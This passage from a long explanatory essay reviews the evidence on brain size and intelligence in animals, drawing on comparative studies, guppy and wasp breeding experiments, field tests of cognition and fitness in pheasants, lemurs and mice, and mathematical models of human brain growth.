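Birds fit this account. Species whose chicks hatch helpless and depend on their parents for food have larger brains as adults than species whose chicks feed themselves from the start. Van Schaik and colleagues cite a study of 1,176 bird species, which found that species that feed their young for longer have larger adult brains. Among the Tanganyikan cichlids, species that lay larger eggs and care for their young longer also have larger brains.

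In *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates*, Song, Griesser and van Schaik (2025) extended the test to 2,580 species. For a given adult body size, species with larger newborns had larger brains in mammals, birds and cartilaginous fishes (sharks, rays and their relatives). They found no such overall link in lampreys, ray-finned fishes, amphibians or reptiles.

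Body temperature may account for part of the difference. When an animal cools, its body's energy use falls much more than its brain's, so the brain takes a larger share of the animal's energy while working less well. Among 1,059 species, larger newborns and warmer bodies were each associated with larger brains, and the two together had a stronger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Once Song and colleagues included body temperature, basal metabolic rate had no direct effect on brain size in either birds or mammals. This is evidence against the simple idea that an animal that burns more energy can support a larger brain, but it doesn't refute the wider expensive brain hypothesis.

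### Brains that became smaller

Brains sometimes shrink as species evolve, which suggests that a large brain is not always worth having. In *Bigger is not always better*, Safi, Seid and Dechmann (2005) inferred that relative brain size fell in bat lineages that evolved fast flight and rose in those that evolved manoeuvrable flight through cluttered habitats. A bat that hunts in open sky has fewer branches to avoid, so it may need less brain.

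The brains of common shrews shrink every winter. Lázaro, Hertel and colleagues (2018), in *Cognitive skills of common shrews vary with seasonal changes in skull size and brain mass*, report that brain mass fell by 21 percent in winter and grew back by 17 percent in spring. In a learning task, winter shrews travelled farther to find food than summer or spring shrews. The smaller winter brain seems to work less well, but a shrew may still be better off with it when insects are scarce. This is stronger evidence of an energy saving than most comparisons between species, although winter shrews also differ from the others in age and condition.

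The small brain of the mouse goat, *Myotragus*, is harder to interpret because, under the model, brains should shrink with either fewer predators (a lower *b*) or scarcer food (a higher *c*).

Domestic animals are a better test of whether food alone determines brain size, because people feed them. If it did, their brains should have grown, but the anatomist Dieter Kruska estimated that a domestic pig's brain is about a third smaller than that of a wild boar of the same body size. Farm life may demand less of a brain, and breeding for tameness may also have reduced brain size indirectly. Pohle, Zalewski and colleagues (*Domestication effect of reduced brain size is reverted when mink become feral*, 2023) found that American mink descended from escaped farm animals had regained nearly all of the lost brain size within about 50 generations. This suggests that a larger brain helps mink in the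 wild, though it doesn't show which brain functions matter.

Researchers disagree about whether human brains have also shrunk. In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?* (2021), DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues looked for changes in the direction of the brain-size trend across 985 fossil and modern skulls, and dated a decrease to the last 3,000 years. They suggested that people could manage with smaller brains once they shared knowledge and made decisions in groups. Villmoare and Grabowski reanalysed the data in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction in human brain size?* (2022) and found no decrease. They objected that only 23 of the skulls came from the critical period, and from places as far apart as England, China and Mali, where complex societies arose at different times. DeSilva and colleagues replied in *Human Brains Have Shrunk* (2023)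 that the real questions are when and why the decrease happened. A few dozen skulls are too few to settle the date, and without a date there is little evidence that shared knowledge explains the decrease.

### Do larger-brained species solve more problems?

MacLean, Hare and colleagues (2014), in *The evolution of self-control*, gave two tasks to 567 animals from 36 species. In one task, the animal first learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then replaced it with a transparent tube, and the animal had to go round to the end again instead of reaching straight for the food. In the other, the animal watched food being moved from its usual hiding place to a new one and had to search in the new place. Species with larger brains did better, and absolute brain size predicted their scores better than relative brain size.

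Benson-Amram, Dantzer and colleagues (2016), in *Brain size predicts problem-solving ability in mammalian carnivores*, gave latched boxes of food to 140 zoo animals from 39 species. About 35 percent of the animals opened a box, and success was more common in species with larger brains for their body size. Both studies support a link between brains and problem-solving, but their results differ on which measure of brain size matters. Each task also covers only a small part of the range of problems in the definition of intelligence, and opening a latch takes persistence and suitable paws as well.

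Healy and Rowe (2007), in *A critique of comparative studies of brain size*, argue that total brain size is a poor measure of cognition because the brain's parts have different functions. Some fish, for example, have large brains because they sense electric fields, and primates with larger brains handle objects in more complex ways. Van Schaik and colleagues accept that better senses and finer movement alone could explain some differences in brain size. They think comparisons within a species are more convincing because its members have much the same senses and limbs. The modest link between brain size and test scores in people also appears in chimpanzees and chestnut thrushes, although researchers measured head size rather than brain size in the thrushes.

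The number of neurons may be a better measure of intelligence than brain size. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth told Scientific American that, across species, intelligence correlates tightly only with the number of neurons in the cortex together with the speed at which they work. In most mammals, neurons get larger as the brain does, but in primates they stay nearly the same size. When a primate brain doubles in mass, its neurons roughly double in number, while in rodents the number rises by only about 60 percent. A rodent would need a 45-kilogram brain to have as many neurons as a 1.4-kilogram human brain.

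### Physical limits on larger brains

Adding neurons makes a brain larger and its neurons farther apart, so the axons between them must be longer, and also thicker if signals are to arrive as quickly. Thicker axons use more energy and push the neurons still farther apart. Signals take over 100 times longer to cross an elephant's brain than a honeybee's. Large brains are divided into specialised areas with few long connections between them, which reduces the wiring needed, but the share of space taken up by wiring still increases with brain size.

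Evolution could in principle shrink the neurons instead, but very thin axons produce false signals. Neurons send signals by opening protein valves called ion channels, and the random motion of molecules sometimes opens one by accident. This hardly matters in a thick axon, where it takes many open channels to start a signal. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that in an axon about 150 to 200 nanometres wide, a single accidental opening can set off a false signal. The thinnest axons in the brain may already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce over 100. Stiffer channels would open by accident less often but would take more energy to open.

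Laughlin doubts that these problems set a hard limit and expects diminishing returns instead, which the model represents with a logarithm. Engineers face a similar trade-off between noise, size and energy in computer chips, though they aren't restricted to neurons.

### Why correlations cannot show what evolution selected

A correlation across species doesn't show which trait changed first. Long parental care may have allowed larger brains to evolve, but larger brains may also have made parents better at finding food for their young. Van Schaik and colleagues expect that each trait influenced the other, and point out that most of the usual statistical methods assume influence in only one direction.

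Correlations can also disappear when researchers add another variable. In the study of 1,176 birds, brain size at first seemed to correlate with group size, lasting social bonds and ecological niche, but those links nearly vanished once the researchers accounted for parental provisioning. Sociality may have had little to do with the evolution of bird brains, or it may have mattered but been harder to measure accurately than provisioning.

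Relative brain size can also rise when the brain itself hasn't changed. If selection favours smaller bodies and the brain shrinks more slowly than the body, the species ends up with a relatively large brain that need not reflect greater intelligence. This may partly explain the relative brain size of the dwarf fox of the Channel Islands.

Statistical methods can narrow the possible explanations. Closely related species inherit much of their anatomy from the same ancestor, so researchers adjust for ancestry to avoid counting one evolutionary change many times. Song and colleagues also drew ten diagrams of how body temperature, climate, metabolic rate and newborn size might affect one another and the brain, then checked which fitted the data. But a good fit can't rule out explanations that weren't among the ten, and the diagrams couldn't represent traits that influence each other.

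## Breeding experiments and studies of wild animals

Breeding experiments let researchers change one trait, such as brain size, and see what changes with it, which comparisons between species do not. Researchers usually keep several separate lines from the same starting population, because a trait can drift up or down by chance in a small population. If every line bred for larger brains ends up with smaller guts, chance is an unlikely explanation.

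In breeding experiments, researchers select directly for larger brains, and the guts shrink through indirect selection. This makes breeding a good way to find the costs and benefits of a larger brain, at least under laboratory conditions. It can't show that natural selection favours larger brains, because people decide which animals breed. To test this, biologists give wild animals cognitive tests and follow them to see which survive and raise young.

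### Guppies bred for brain size

The best-known experiment used laboratory guppies whose ancestors came from a river in Trinidad. Researchers can't weigh a living guppy's brain, so they let each pair produce at least two clutches and then killed the parents to weigh their brains. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* (Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues, 2015) describes how they chose which offspring to breed. For each parent, they predicted brain mass from body length and subtracted the prediction from the actual mass, then added the two parents' results. Each of three separate populations began with 75 pairs. Offspring of the 15 pairs with the highest totals founded a large-brained line, and offspring of the 15 with the lowest founded a small-brained line.

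After only two generations, relative brain size differed by 9 percent between the large-brained and small-brained lines, while body size stayed the same. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2015), in *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*, compared the third generation with the starting population and found that brains were about 4 percent heavier in the large-brained lines. In the small-brained lines, they were 8 percent lighter in males and 3 percent lighter in females. Large-brained fish may therefore do better than small-brained ones partly because a smaller brain does harm.

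In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) tested whether female fish could learn to associate a number with food. They placed a card with two symbols and a card with four at opposite sides of the tank, and always put the food beside the same number. Later they put up the cards without food and noted which side each fish swam to first. They reported that large-brained females did better (*P* = 0.006).

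The larger brains also had drawbacks. Kotrschal, Corral‐Lopez and colleagues (2015) report in *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency* that large-brained fish produced fewer offspring and had smaller guts, by 8 percent in females and 20 percent in males. These results match the expensive tissue hypothesis and come from an experiment rather than a comparison of species.

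The reason for the smaller guts is less certain. When Chen and colleagues measured gene activity in the front part of the brain, only one gene differed clearly between the large-brained and small-brained lines. That gene helps control blood vessel growth, and reducing its activity in zebrafish larvae gave them smaller brains. Since other organs need blood vessels too, the gene might affect the gut directly, without any competition for energy.

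### The dispute over the learning test

Healy and Rowe, who had earlier criticised total brain size as a measure of cognition, doubted that the large-brained fish had learned better. Kotrschal and colleagues answered the objections one by one.

One objection was that small-brained fish might not have eaten during training, and so had no chance to learn where the food was. But the fish got no other food, and the researchers knew that all of them ate every day, which convincingly answers the objection.

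Healy and Rowe also suggested that large-brained females might have been hungrier, because their brains needed more energy, and so had more opportunity to learn. Kotrschal and colleagues responded by testing 24 females, and found that large-brained fish were no more likely than small-brained fish to eat an unfamiliar food. This is weak evidence that the fish were equally hungry, since two fish can both accept a pellet when one is much hungrier. In a later experiment that measured how much the fish ate, large-brained females averaged 47 pellets a meal and small-brained females 37. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the experiment had only three tanks of each kind of female, too few to show that their appetites were equal.

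The large-brained fish may have chosen the card with four symbols because they already preferred it. To check, the researchers tested untrained fish from the same lines and found no significant difference in preference (*P* = 0.192). Healy and Rowe objected that these were different fish from the ones in the learning test. Kotrschal and colleagues correctly replied that random samples from the same lines should share any inherited preference. But a significant difference among trained fish and a non-significant one among untrained fish don't, on their own, show that training caused the difference. Showing that would require a direct comparison of the two results, which the reply doesn't include.

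The last objection was that large-brained fish might see the symbols better because their brain's visual region is larger. Kotrschal and colleagues point out that brain regions had the same proportions in both sets of lines, with no sign of a shift from smell towards sight. Still, a brain that is larger overall has a larger visual region, so better sight could explain some of the difference.

The best answer to the critics may be a maze experiment by Kotrschal and colleagues in which the reward was a chance to mate. They report that large-brained males learned the maze faster, which neither hunger nor a preference for four symbols would explain.

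### What a larger brain did for the guppies

To see whether large brains help guppies survive, Kotrschal and colleagues built six artificial streams and stocked each with 800 adult fish, half from the large-brained lines. After six weeks they added a pike cichlid, a natural predator of guppies, to each stream. By week 20, 50.2 percent of the large-brained females were alive, compared with 43.6 percent of the small-brained ones. In males, brain size made no significant difference (38.3 percent of the large-brained and 40.0 percent of the small-brained survived).

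The researchers think large-brained females were better at evading the predator. Large-brained males are more colourful, which makes them easier to see and may have cancelled out the advantage. Brain size had no effect on survival before the predators arrived, which fits this explanation, but only about 1 percent of the fish died in that period.

Guppies in the streams could also meet the energy needs of a large brain unusually easily, because each day the researchers gave them almost as much food as they could eat.

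Kotrschal and colleagues found no sign that large-brained guppies make up for their smaller guts by digesting food better. Fish from the large-brained and small-brained lines absorbed about a quarter of the energy in their food, but the researchers had to pool so much material that they had only 12 measurements. Large-brained females grew more slowly in their first ten weeks, though males did not. By the age of two, fish from both sets of lines were about the same size. The females' slower early growth could still matter in the wild, because a young guppy's size strongly affects when it matures and whether it survives.

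So a large-brained female guppy is more likely to survive among predators but grows more slowly at first and has fewer young. Nobody has combined these effects into a single measure of fitness, and the balance would probably differ between a river full of predators and one with little food. The guppy results suggest that the benefits, *b*, and costs, *c*, in the earlier model are both above zero, but they don't show which brain size is best.

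### Flies and wasps

Researchers can also breed animals for learning itself, as Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki did with fruit flies in the early 2000s. *What are the costs of learning?* (Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues, 2019) reports that the flies bred for better learning competed less well as larvae, and cites later work linking better learning to shorter lives. It counts the larvae's handicap as a cost of having the ability, whether or not the animal uses it.

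Using the ability to learn also shortens the time flies survive without food. Mery and Kawecki trained ordinary flies and then starved them. *Reinforcement learning when your life depends on it* (Jiang, Foyard and van Rossum, 2024) reports that the trained flies died about 20 percent faster than untrained ones. Females that had formed a long-term memory lasted 22 hours without food instead of 26. When flies have food, they eat much more after learning.

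Flies also have a kind of memory that uses almost no extra energy but fades within about four days. When hungry flies learn to avoid an electric shock, they stop forming the kind that uses more energy. Jiang and colleagues simulated flies that had to balance the risk of starving against the risk of meeting a danger they had failed to remember. Those that switched between the two kinds of memory, depending partly on how much energy they had left, lived longer than those that always used one kind.

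This is a larger increase in energy use than anyone has found in people doing a mental task. Jiang and colleagues estimate that a fly's full energy reserve is about 1 joule. In the earlier worked example, a person thinking hard uses that much extra energy in just over a second.

Liefting and colleagues bred faster-learning lines of *Nasonia vitripennis*, a tiny wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae. They let females feed on pupae for an hour against a blue or yellow background, then put them on the other colour with no pupae. A day later they released the wasps into a T-shaped maze with blue on one side and yellow on the other. They bred four lines from wasps that learned quickly and four control lines from wasps chosen at random. On a scale where 0 means no learned preference and 100 means a perfect one, the selected lines' score rose from 23 to 34 in ten generations. The selected wasps'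 brains did not become larger, so learning can improve without extra brain tissue, at least in this species.

The quick learners had about as much fat as the control wasps, were about the same size, and produced similar numbers of eggs and offspring. Their estimated death rate was 22 percent higher, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 12 percent lower to 69 percent higher, so their true death rate could still be substantially higher than the controls'. These wasps also had unlimited honey and water, whereas the flies' memories shortened their lives when food ran out.

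Liefting and colleagues did find one hint that better learning has a small disadvantage. They stopped selecting for learning in some lines after the tenth generation and continued with an occasional round in others. By generation 32, the lines where selection had stopped scored lower than the others, though still higher than the controls. The researchers conclude that learning ability was slowly declining in those lines, as it would if quick learners left slightly fewer young. But the other lines had gone through three more rounds of selection, so they may have improved instead.

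*No gains for bigger brains* (van der Woude, Groothuis and Smid, 2019) reports a more discouraging result from the same species. For 25 generations, the researchers bred large-brained and small-brained lines by selecting the wasps with the widest or narrowest heads relative to their bodies. Brain tissue responded much more slowly than in guppies, but the large-brained lines eventually had 16 percent more neuropil, the tissue where nerve cells connect, than the small-brained lines. The researchers then trained wasps to associate the smell of vanilla or chocolate with fly pupae. In tests of more than 5,000 wasps, the large-brained lines remembered no better than the small-brained ones.

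The large-brained wasps also died sooner. A single learning session shortened their lives further, whereas it had no significant effect on the small-brained wasps.

Comparisons with the control lines leave it unclear whether a larger brain is purely a disadvantage to a wasp. The large-brained wasps had no more neuropil than the controls, but they had smaller bodies. Small wasps tend to die younger anyway, which van der Woude and colleagues accept may explain part of the result. Both the large-brained and the small-brained lines also remembered better than the controls, and nobody knows why. The only brain region that became relatively larger in the large-brained wasps was the one that first processes smells. If those wasps could detect pupae with a fainter scent, a memory test would not have shown it.

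### What happens to animals after the test

Breeding experiments show what a change in the brain or in learning can do, but not whether the cleverer animals in an ordinary population leave more young. *How does cognition determine an individual’s fitness?* (Madden, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the research on that question. From 2,865 papers, the review selected 45 studies in which researchers tested animals' cognition and then measured their fitness or a proxy for it. It excluded studies of brain size and of animals bred for brain size or cognition, so it does not cover the guppy and wasp breeding experiments.

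The 45 studies covered 26 species, mostly birds, and reported 211 relationships between a measure of cognition and a measure of fitness. Of these, 149 (71 percent) were not statistically significant. In 48, animals that learned faster, made fewer errors or had better self-control were fitter, and in the other 14 they were less fit. Over two-thirds of the significant results also had some restriction, such as applying to only one sex or depending on body mass.

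If cognition had no effect on fitness and researchers reported every test, about 11 of the 211 tests would pass the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance, roughly half in each direction. The studies reported 62 significant results, far more of them positive than negative. This excess means that cognition sometimes affects fitness or that researchers have reported their results selectively, and probably both.

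Links with survival were more common than links with reproduction. After allowing for differences such as sample size, Madden and colleagues estimated a 43 percent chance that a test involving survival would give a significant result, and a 9 percent chance for one involving reproduction. This gap may be due more to how reproduction was measured than to a real difference in the animals. None of the studies recorded how many young an animal produced in its lifetime. At best they counted the young from one year, in species that usually breed for several.

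Performance on broad tasks, such as working out how to open a box, had a 34 percent chance of being significantly linked to fitness, compared with 9 percent for performance on tests of a narrow ability such as short-term spatial memory. A broad task may draw on many abilities, any one of which could help the animal survive.

#### Counting votes

Madden and colleagues had planned a meta-analysis, which combines effect sizes from different studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. After reading the studies closely and extracting what figures they could, they doubted that it would give reliable conclusions. The studies differed greatly in species, tests and measures of fitness, so an average effect would be hard to interpret. They instead used vote-counting, which tallies the positive, negative and non-significant results.

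Vote-counting is unreliable because a study can easily miss a real effect. Suppose that 60 percent of good learners in some species survive the winter, but only 50 percent of poor learners do. A researcher who follows 20 of each has only about a one-in-ten chance of getting a significant result. If 20 researchers did this study, about 18 of the results would count as votes for no relationship, even though the benefit was real. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, a researcher would need to follow nearly 800 animals in total. Madden and colleagues did not calculate how likely each study was to detect an effect, so the 149 non-significant results can't count as findings of no effect.

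But small samples can't be the whole explanation. If cognition usually had a benefit that small studies missed, larger studies should find it more often, yet Madden and colleagues found that larger studies were less likely to report a significant result. One would expect this pattern if small studies were more likely to be published when they found an effect. None of the 45 studies had publicly registered its analysis plan in advance, a step that makes it harder to search the data for a publishable result. The evidence counts against a large, general benefit from better test performance, but not against a small benefit or one that appears only in some conditions.

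### Pheasants and mouse lemurs

For *The quick are the dead*, Madden, Langley and colleagues (2018) raised pheasant chicks under identical conditions, tested them and then followed them in the wild. They could do this because British landowners release hand-reared pheasants for shooting. The chicks first learned which wells held mealworms, using the wells' position in one year and their colour in the next. The researchers then reversed the rule, so that the previously empty wells held the mealworms. Learning a new rule after the old one stops working is called reversal learning, and psychologists often use it to measure flexibility.

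Of the 154 birds with complete records, 76 were alive 60 days after release. The survivors had been about 30 percent slower at reversal than the birds that died. Learning the original rule quickly as a chick was associated with better survival in heavy birds and worse survival in light ones.

Flexibility may have been a disadvantage on that farm, where feeders were full of grain and the food inside the release pen never ran out. A bird that found a good feeder and stuck to it would cover less ground, meet fewer foxes and learn the local hiding places. The researchers found some support for this: chicks that reversed quickly also explored more at five weeks old. But exploration did not predict survival, and among birds still alive the following March, fast reversers visited no more feeders than slow ones.

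The measure of speed is also a weakness. The researchers subtracted each bird's success rate in its first 15 choices from its rate in the last 15. A bird that worked out the new rule within a few choices would already do well in the first 15, have little room to improve, and so count as slow. Some of the survivors counted as slow may therefore have been the quickest. When the researchers analysed the two years separately, the effect was statistically significant in only one, although its estimated size was similar in both.

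Research on grey mouse lemurs, small nocturnal primates from Madagascar, provides evidence in the other direction. For *Cognitive performance is linked to fitness in a wild primate*, Fichtel, Henke-von der Malsburg and Kappeler (2023) caught 198 lemurs, tested their problem-solving, spatial memory, self-control and causal understanding over a few nights at a time, and released them. Among the 147 that completed at least three tests, those with better average scores lived longer, even after the researchers allowed for age, sex, body mass and rainfall.

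A lemur that did well in one test was no more likely to do well in the others, so the average across tests does not measure general intelligence. None of the four tests predicted survival on its own, though problem-solving and self-control came close. The animals that explored most did worse on the cognitive tests but lived longer, other things equal. Fichtel and colleagues suggest that mouse lemurs can get by either by gathering information slowly and making fewer mistakes, or by exploring quickly and making more mistakes but finding more food. If both strategies work about equally well, selection would not be expected to favour the slower one in every lemur.

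A third study may help explain why the results for pheasants and lemurs differ. Rochais, Schradin and Pillay (2023), in *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, tested 143 mice in a South African semi-desert, where food is scarce during the dry summer. Mice that were better at solving problems and controlling their impulses were more likely to survive. Surviving males were also better at reversal learning, the opposite of the result in pheasants. The ability to change a learned response may be more useful where food regularly runs out than where a farmer supplies it, but three species are too few to establish this.

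All three studies measured survival, which is only part of fitness. Madden and colleagues cite an experiment in which male worms bred for better learning of smells survived less well but fathered more offspring. In *Demonstrating the reproductive consequences of cognition* (2025), Healy argues that there is still no clear and compelling evidence that better cognition leads to greater reproductive success. Fichtel and colleagues cite a study in which female Australian magpies with higher general scores reproduced more successfully, but also studies of bowerbirds and babblers that found no such link.

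Healy thinks part of the problem is that researchers borrow standard tests from psychology laboratories. Opening a plastic box may have little to do with the problems a bird must solve to keep its chicks alive. She would rather study how animals learn from their own breeding attempts. In one experiment, zebra finches had to build a nest from material in a colour they disliked. If the nest produced live young, they preferred that colour the next time. This kind of learning could well affect fitness, even if it is unrelated to how well a bird does on the box test.

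### How selection can hide a benefit

Even perfect measurements might show no link between cognition and fitness in a species that depends heavily on cognition. If birds that couldn't remember where they hid their food all starved generations ago, every living bird has a good enough memory, and the remaining differences in test scores might come from hunger or nerves on the day. Madden and colleagues give this as one reason why relationships with fitness may be hard to detect.

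A benefit of intelligence can be very hard to detect even when animals still vary in intelligence. In the earlier model, with *b* = 10 and *c* = 2, the best brain size is 5. A brain 10 percent larger or smaller loses less than 1 percent of the net benefit, because near the best size, the extra cost of a slightly larger brain almost exactly cancels the extra benefit. If most animals' brains are close to the best size for their surroundings, the cleverer animals will do hardly any better than the rest.

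The second step of the argument, that selection favours more intelligence only where its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, is about these small differences. A field study can test whether slightly better cognition would give an animal a net benefit now, but not how much the animal relies on the cognition it already has. For example, the guppies were descended from wild fish and still varied enough in brain size for two generations of breeding to separate them by 9 percent, so selection had not eliminated the variation. If their wild ancestors had brains near the best size for their river, a biologist who followed them would have found almost no link between brain size and fitness, even if a guppy with a brain half that size would soon have been eaten.

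## Mathematical models of human brain growth

Brain size in the human lineage tripled over about four million years, despite the energy needed to maintain larger brains. It did not increase in every branch, since some species of *Homo* had small brains. Researchers cannot rerun the increase with a different diet or social life, and it happened in only one lineage, so experiments and comparisons between species cannot settle what caused it. Some researchers therefore build mathematical models to calculate what kind of brain would evolve under assumed benefits and drawbacks.

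### How a trait can grow without direct selection

In the guppy experiments, guts shrank although nobody was selecting for small guts. An equation by the geneticist Russell Lande describes side effects of this kind:

Δz̄ = Gβ

Here Δz̄ is the change in each trait's average over one generation. The selection gradient, β, is how much relative fitness rises for each extra unit of a trait when the animal's other traits stay the same. G is a table of genetic variances and covariances, which record how much each trait varies genetically and how far traits vary together. For brain size (trait 1) and one other trait (trait 2), the equation becomes

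Δz̄₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂
Δz̄₂ = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂

Suppose that both traits have a genetic variance of 1 and that their covariance is 0.6. There is no direct selection on brain size, so β₁ is 0, and the gradient on the other trait, β₂, is 0.5. Then

brain size: 1 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3
other trait: 0.6 × 0 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.5

Average brain size rises by 0.3 units, even though a larger brain adds nothing to fitness on its own. It would still rise by 0.1 units if the energy a brain uses made direct selection on brain size negative (β₁ = −0.2).

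The equation works best over short periods, because G changes as genes spread. In the classical theory, as long as every combination of traits has some genetic variation, genetic correlations affect only the route that evolution takes, and the population still ends up at a fitness peak.

*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) uses a newer theory in which correlations can also change where evolution ends. An animal's traits develop from its genes according to rules, such as how much tissue a given amount of energy can build. These rules allow only some combinations of genes and traits to exist. If fitness is height on a hillside, the possible combinations form a footpath across it. Evolution stops at the highest point of the path, which may be well below the top of the hill. Moving the path changes the stopping point even if the hill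 stays the same.

### A model of how females spend energy

González-Forero's model follows females from birth to age 47. Each has a stock of skills and three types of tissue, which are brain tissue, ovarian follicles almost ready to release an egg, and other body tissue. Some of her energy maintains her existing tissue, and the rest goes into growth. Her genes control how she divides the growth energy among the three tissues at each age, and this division is what evolves.

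Many of the model's numbers come from measurements. A kilogram of brain uses 313 megajoules a year, about ten times as much as a kilogram of other body tissue. At that rate, a 1.3-kilogram brain uses 13 watts, less than the 17 watts quoted earlier for an adult.

Part of the brain's energy goes into learning and remembering skills. A more skilled female gets more food and so has more energy for growth. She may have to find food alone, find it with a partner, outwit a rival, or work with a partner to outwit another pair. Researchers set how often she faces each kind of challenge in the model.

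They also set how strongly the returns to learning diminish. A female who already knows ten ways of getting food gains very little from an eleventh if returns diminish strongly, but nearly as much as she gained from the tenth if they diminish weakly.

González-Forero gets adult brain and body sizes close to those of six *Homo* species by changing only the mix of challenges, the returns to learning and the way partners' skills combine. The match is less accurate for a seventh hominin (member of the human lineage), the small-brained *Australopithecus afarensis*. In the simulation of our own species, 60 percent of the challenges are ecological (a female faces them alone), 30 percent are cooperative and 10 percent are contests between pairs. The adult brain grows from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms and the body from about 30 to 50 kilograms. Females also become fertile later, but are more fertile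 as adults.

Some of the increase in brain size in the simulation happens before any evolution. When González-Forero switches the settings from those for *Australopithecus* to those for *Homo sapiens*, females with the same genes develop brains and bodies close in size to those of *Homo habilis*, an early member of our genus.

### Why the brain grows in the model

In the model, a female's fertility is proportional to her follicle count, and her chance of surviving from one age to the next is constant. Direct selection can therefore act only on follicle count. Two females with the same follicle count at every age have the same fitness, even if one has a brain twice as large. If the genetic covariance between brain size and follicle count were zero, brain size would not evolve.

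This covariance changes with age. Energy that goes into the brain early in life can't go into follicles, but the skills a larger brain acquires can later bring in more food. At an early stage of the human simulation, genes for a larger brain at age 20 tend to go with fewer follicles at age 6 and more at age 30. (The ancestral females in the model become fertile very young.) Selection is weaker at later ages, but the positive covariance with late follicle count is large enough to compensate.

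Brain size grows in this way only under certain conditions. One is a challenging ecology, where females often have to use their own skills to find food. Cooperation favours smaller brains, because a female can rely on her partner's skills. Competition between individuals can start an arms race in brain size, but the energy required keeps it from producing stable brains and bodies of human size.

Human-sized brains also require weakly diminishing returns to learning. González-Forero suggests that these could come from cumulative culture, since even a skilled person can keep learning useful things from a population that has built up a lot of knowledge. This is plausible, but the model doesn't include copying or a growing body of shared knowledge. A habitat with many kinds of food, each requiring its own skill, might have the same effect.

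The outcome also depends on the ancestral genes. With the settings for *Homo sapiens*, one set leads to a human-sized brain, but another, which produces smaller bodies, leads to females with no brain. The second outcome is unrealistic, but it shows that a challenging ecology and good returns to learning are not always enough to produce a human-sized brain.

### Why a by-product can still be useful

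*Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) describes the human brain in the model as a *spandrel*, a term Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin borrowed from architecture for a by-product of selection for something else.

A by-product can still be useful. The brain in the model stores the skills that a female uses to get food, and food lets her grow more follicles. "Not directly selected" means only that the brain affects fitness solely through other traits. Teeth are also useful, yet if two animals ate equally well, the one with better teeth might have no more young.

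González-Forero and Gómez-Robles call the combined effect of a trait on fitness, including its effects through other traits, *total selection*. In the human simulation, total selection at first favours larger brains and later becomes slightly negative, so the final brain is a little larger than would be best. Genes in the model affect brain size only through how females divide their growth energy, and by then hardly any change in that division would raise fitness, so the brain doesn't shrink.

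The model has no direct selection on the brain because of how it defines survival and fertility. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles accept that this is "perhaps trivial in hindsight". The model shows that human-sized brains could evolve without direct selection on brain size, but not that they did. An earlier study concluded that selection for brain size must have driven the increase, but it assumed that selection on other traits was irrelevant. Both conclusions depend heavily on which traits the researchers allowed selection to act on. A version of the model in which skilled females also live longer would be a fairer test.

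González-Forero and Gómez-Robles also cite evidence that genes associated with skull shape are more active in the female reproductive system, and that many of the same genes are active in the brain and the testis. This makes it more plausible that some mutations affect both brain size and fertility, but it does not show that they usually increase both, which the model requires.

### How well the model fits the evidence

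The match with adult brain and body sizes is less impressive than it looks. Twelve of the model's 26 parameters come directly from data. The researchers adjusted several others by hand until the simulated growth curves roughly matched real ones. For each species, they then searched for the mix of four challenges that best matched its adult brain and body size. Because the four proportions must add up to one, this gave them three free proportions to fit only two numbers.

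Evidence that wasn't used to fit the model is a better test of it. The model best fits the three large-brained species (*Homo heidelbergensis*, Neanderthals and modern humans) when returns to learning diminish weakly, and the earlier species when they diminish strongly. If weakly diminishing returns reflect cumulative culture, that culture should have appeared after *Homo erectus* evolved and before *Homo heidelbergensis* did. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles point out that studies of stone tools suggest a similar date.

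The simulated histories are less convincing than the end points. To convert them into years, the researchers assume, without calibration, that each step of evolution takes 11,500 years. On that assumption, *Homo heidelbergensis* reaches its full brain size about 1.1 million years after starting from brains like those of *Homo habilis*. In the fossil record, brains of that size don't appear until about 600,000 years ago, much later than the model implies. The simulation for *Homo habilis* is even stranger, with brain size swinging between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before it settles.

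The model also gets parts of childhood wrong. Simulated brains grow in spurts that don't appear in combined data from many children, although averaging could hide spurts that happen at different ages in different children. Girls in the model become fertile before their last growth spurt, while real girls become fertile after it.

### Brains for storing knowledge

*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) includes copying in its model. It proposes that selection favours larger brains because they can store and manage more useful knowledge, whether animals learn it alone or from others.

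Their simulation follows 50 groups, which start with ten individuals each, for 200,000 generations. An individual learns alone or from its parent, and may then learn more, either alone or from other adults. Its chance of dying before it can reproduce is

*d* = (*b*²/10,000) × e^(−λ*a*/*b*)

where *b* is brain size on a scale up to 100, *a* is the amount of knowledge in the brain, which can't exceed *b*, and λ is how much knowledge helps survival. With λ = 2, an individual with a brain of size 50 has a 25 percent chance of dying if the brain is empty, 9 percent if it is half full and 3 percent if it is full. So a large brain is a serious disadvantage unless there is enough knowledge to fill it.

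For any fixed amount of knowledge, a smaller brain is safer, so direct selection, in Lande's terms, acts against brain size, as in the example with a gradient of −0.2. Brains still grow because larger ones can hold more knowledge. This model is closer to González-Forero's than the word "by-product" suggests, since in both a brain is valuable for what its owner learns.

Under some conditions, brain growth reinforces itself because knowledge supports larger groups, larger groups have more knowledge to copy, and having more to copy favours larger brains that are better at copying. Muthukrishna and colleagues say a population has cumulative culture when an average member would have less than a 0.1 percent chance of acquiring the group's average level of knowledge alone.

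Few simulated populations get this far. Copying has to be almost perfect if the first generation learns only alone, and each act of copying must preserve more than about 85 percent of the knowledge if everyone starts as a copier. It also helps if ancestors are already good at learning alone, so that there is something worth copying, and if knowledge greatly improves survival. These requirements would explain why many animals copy one another but cumulative culture is rare.

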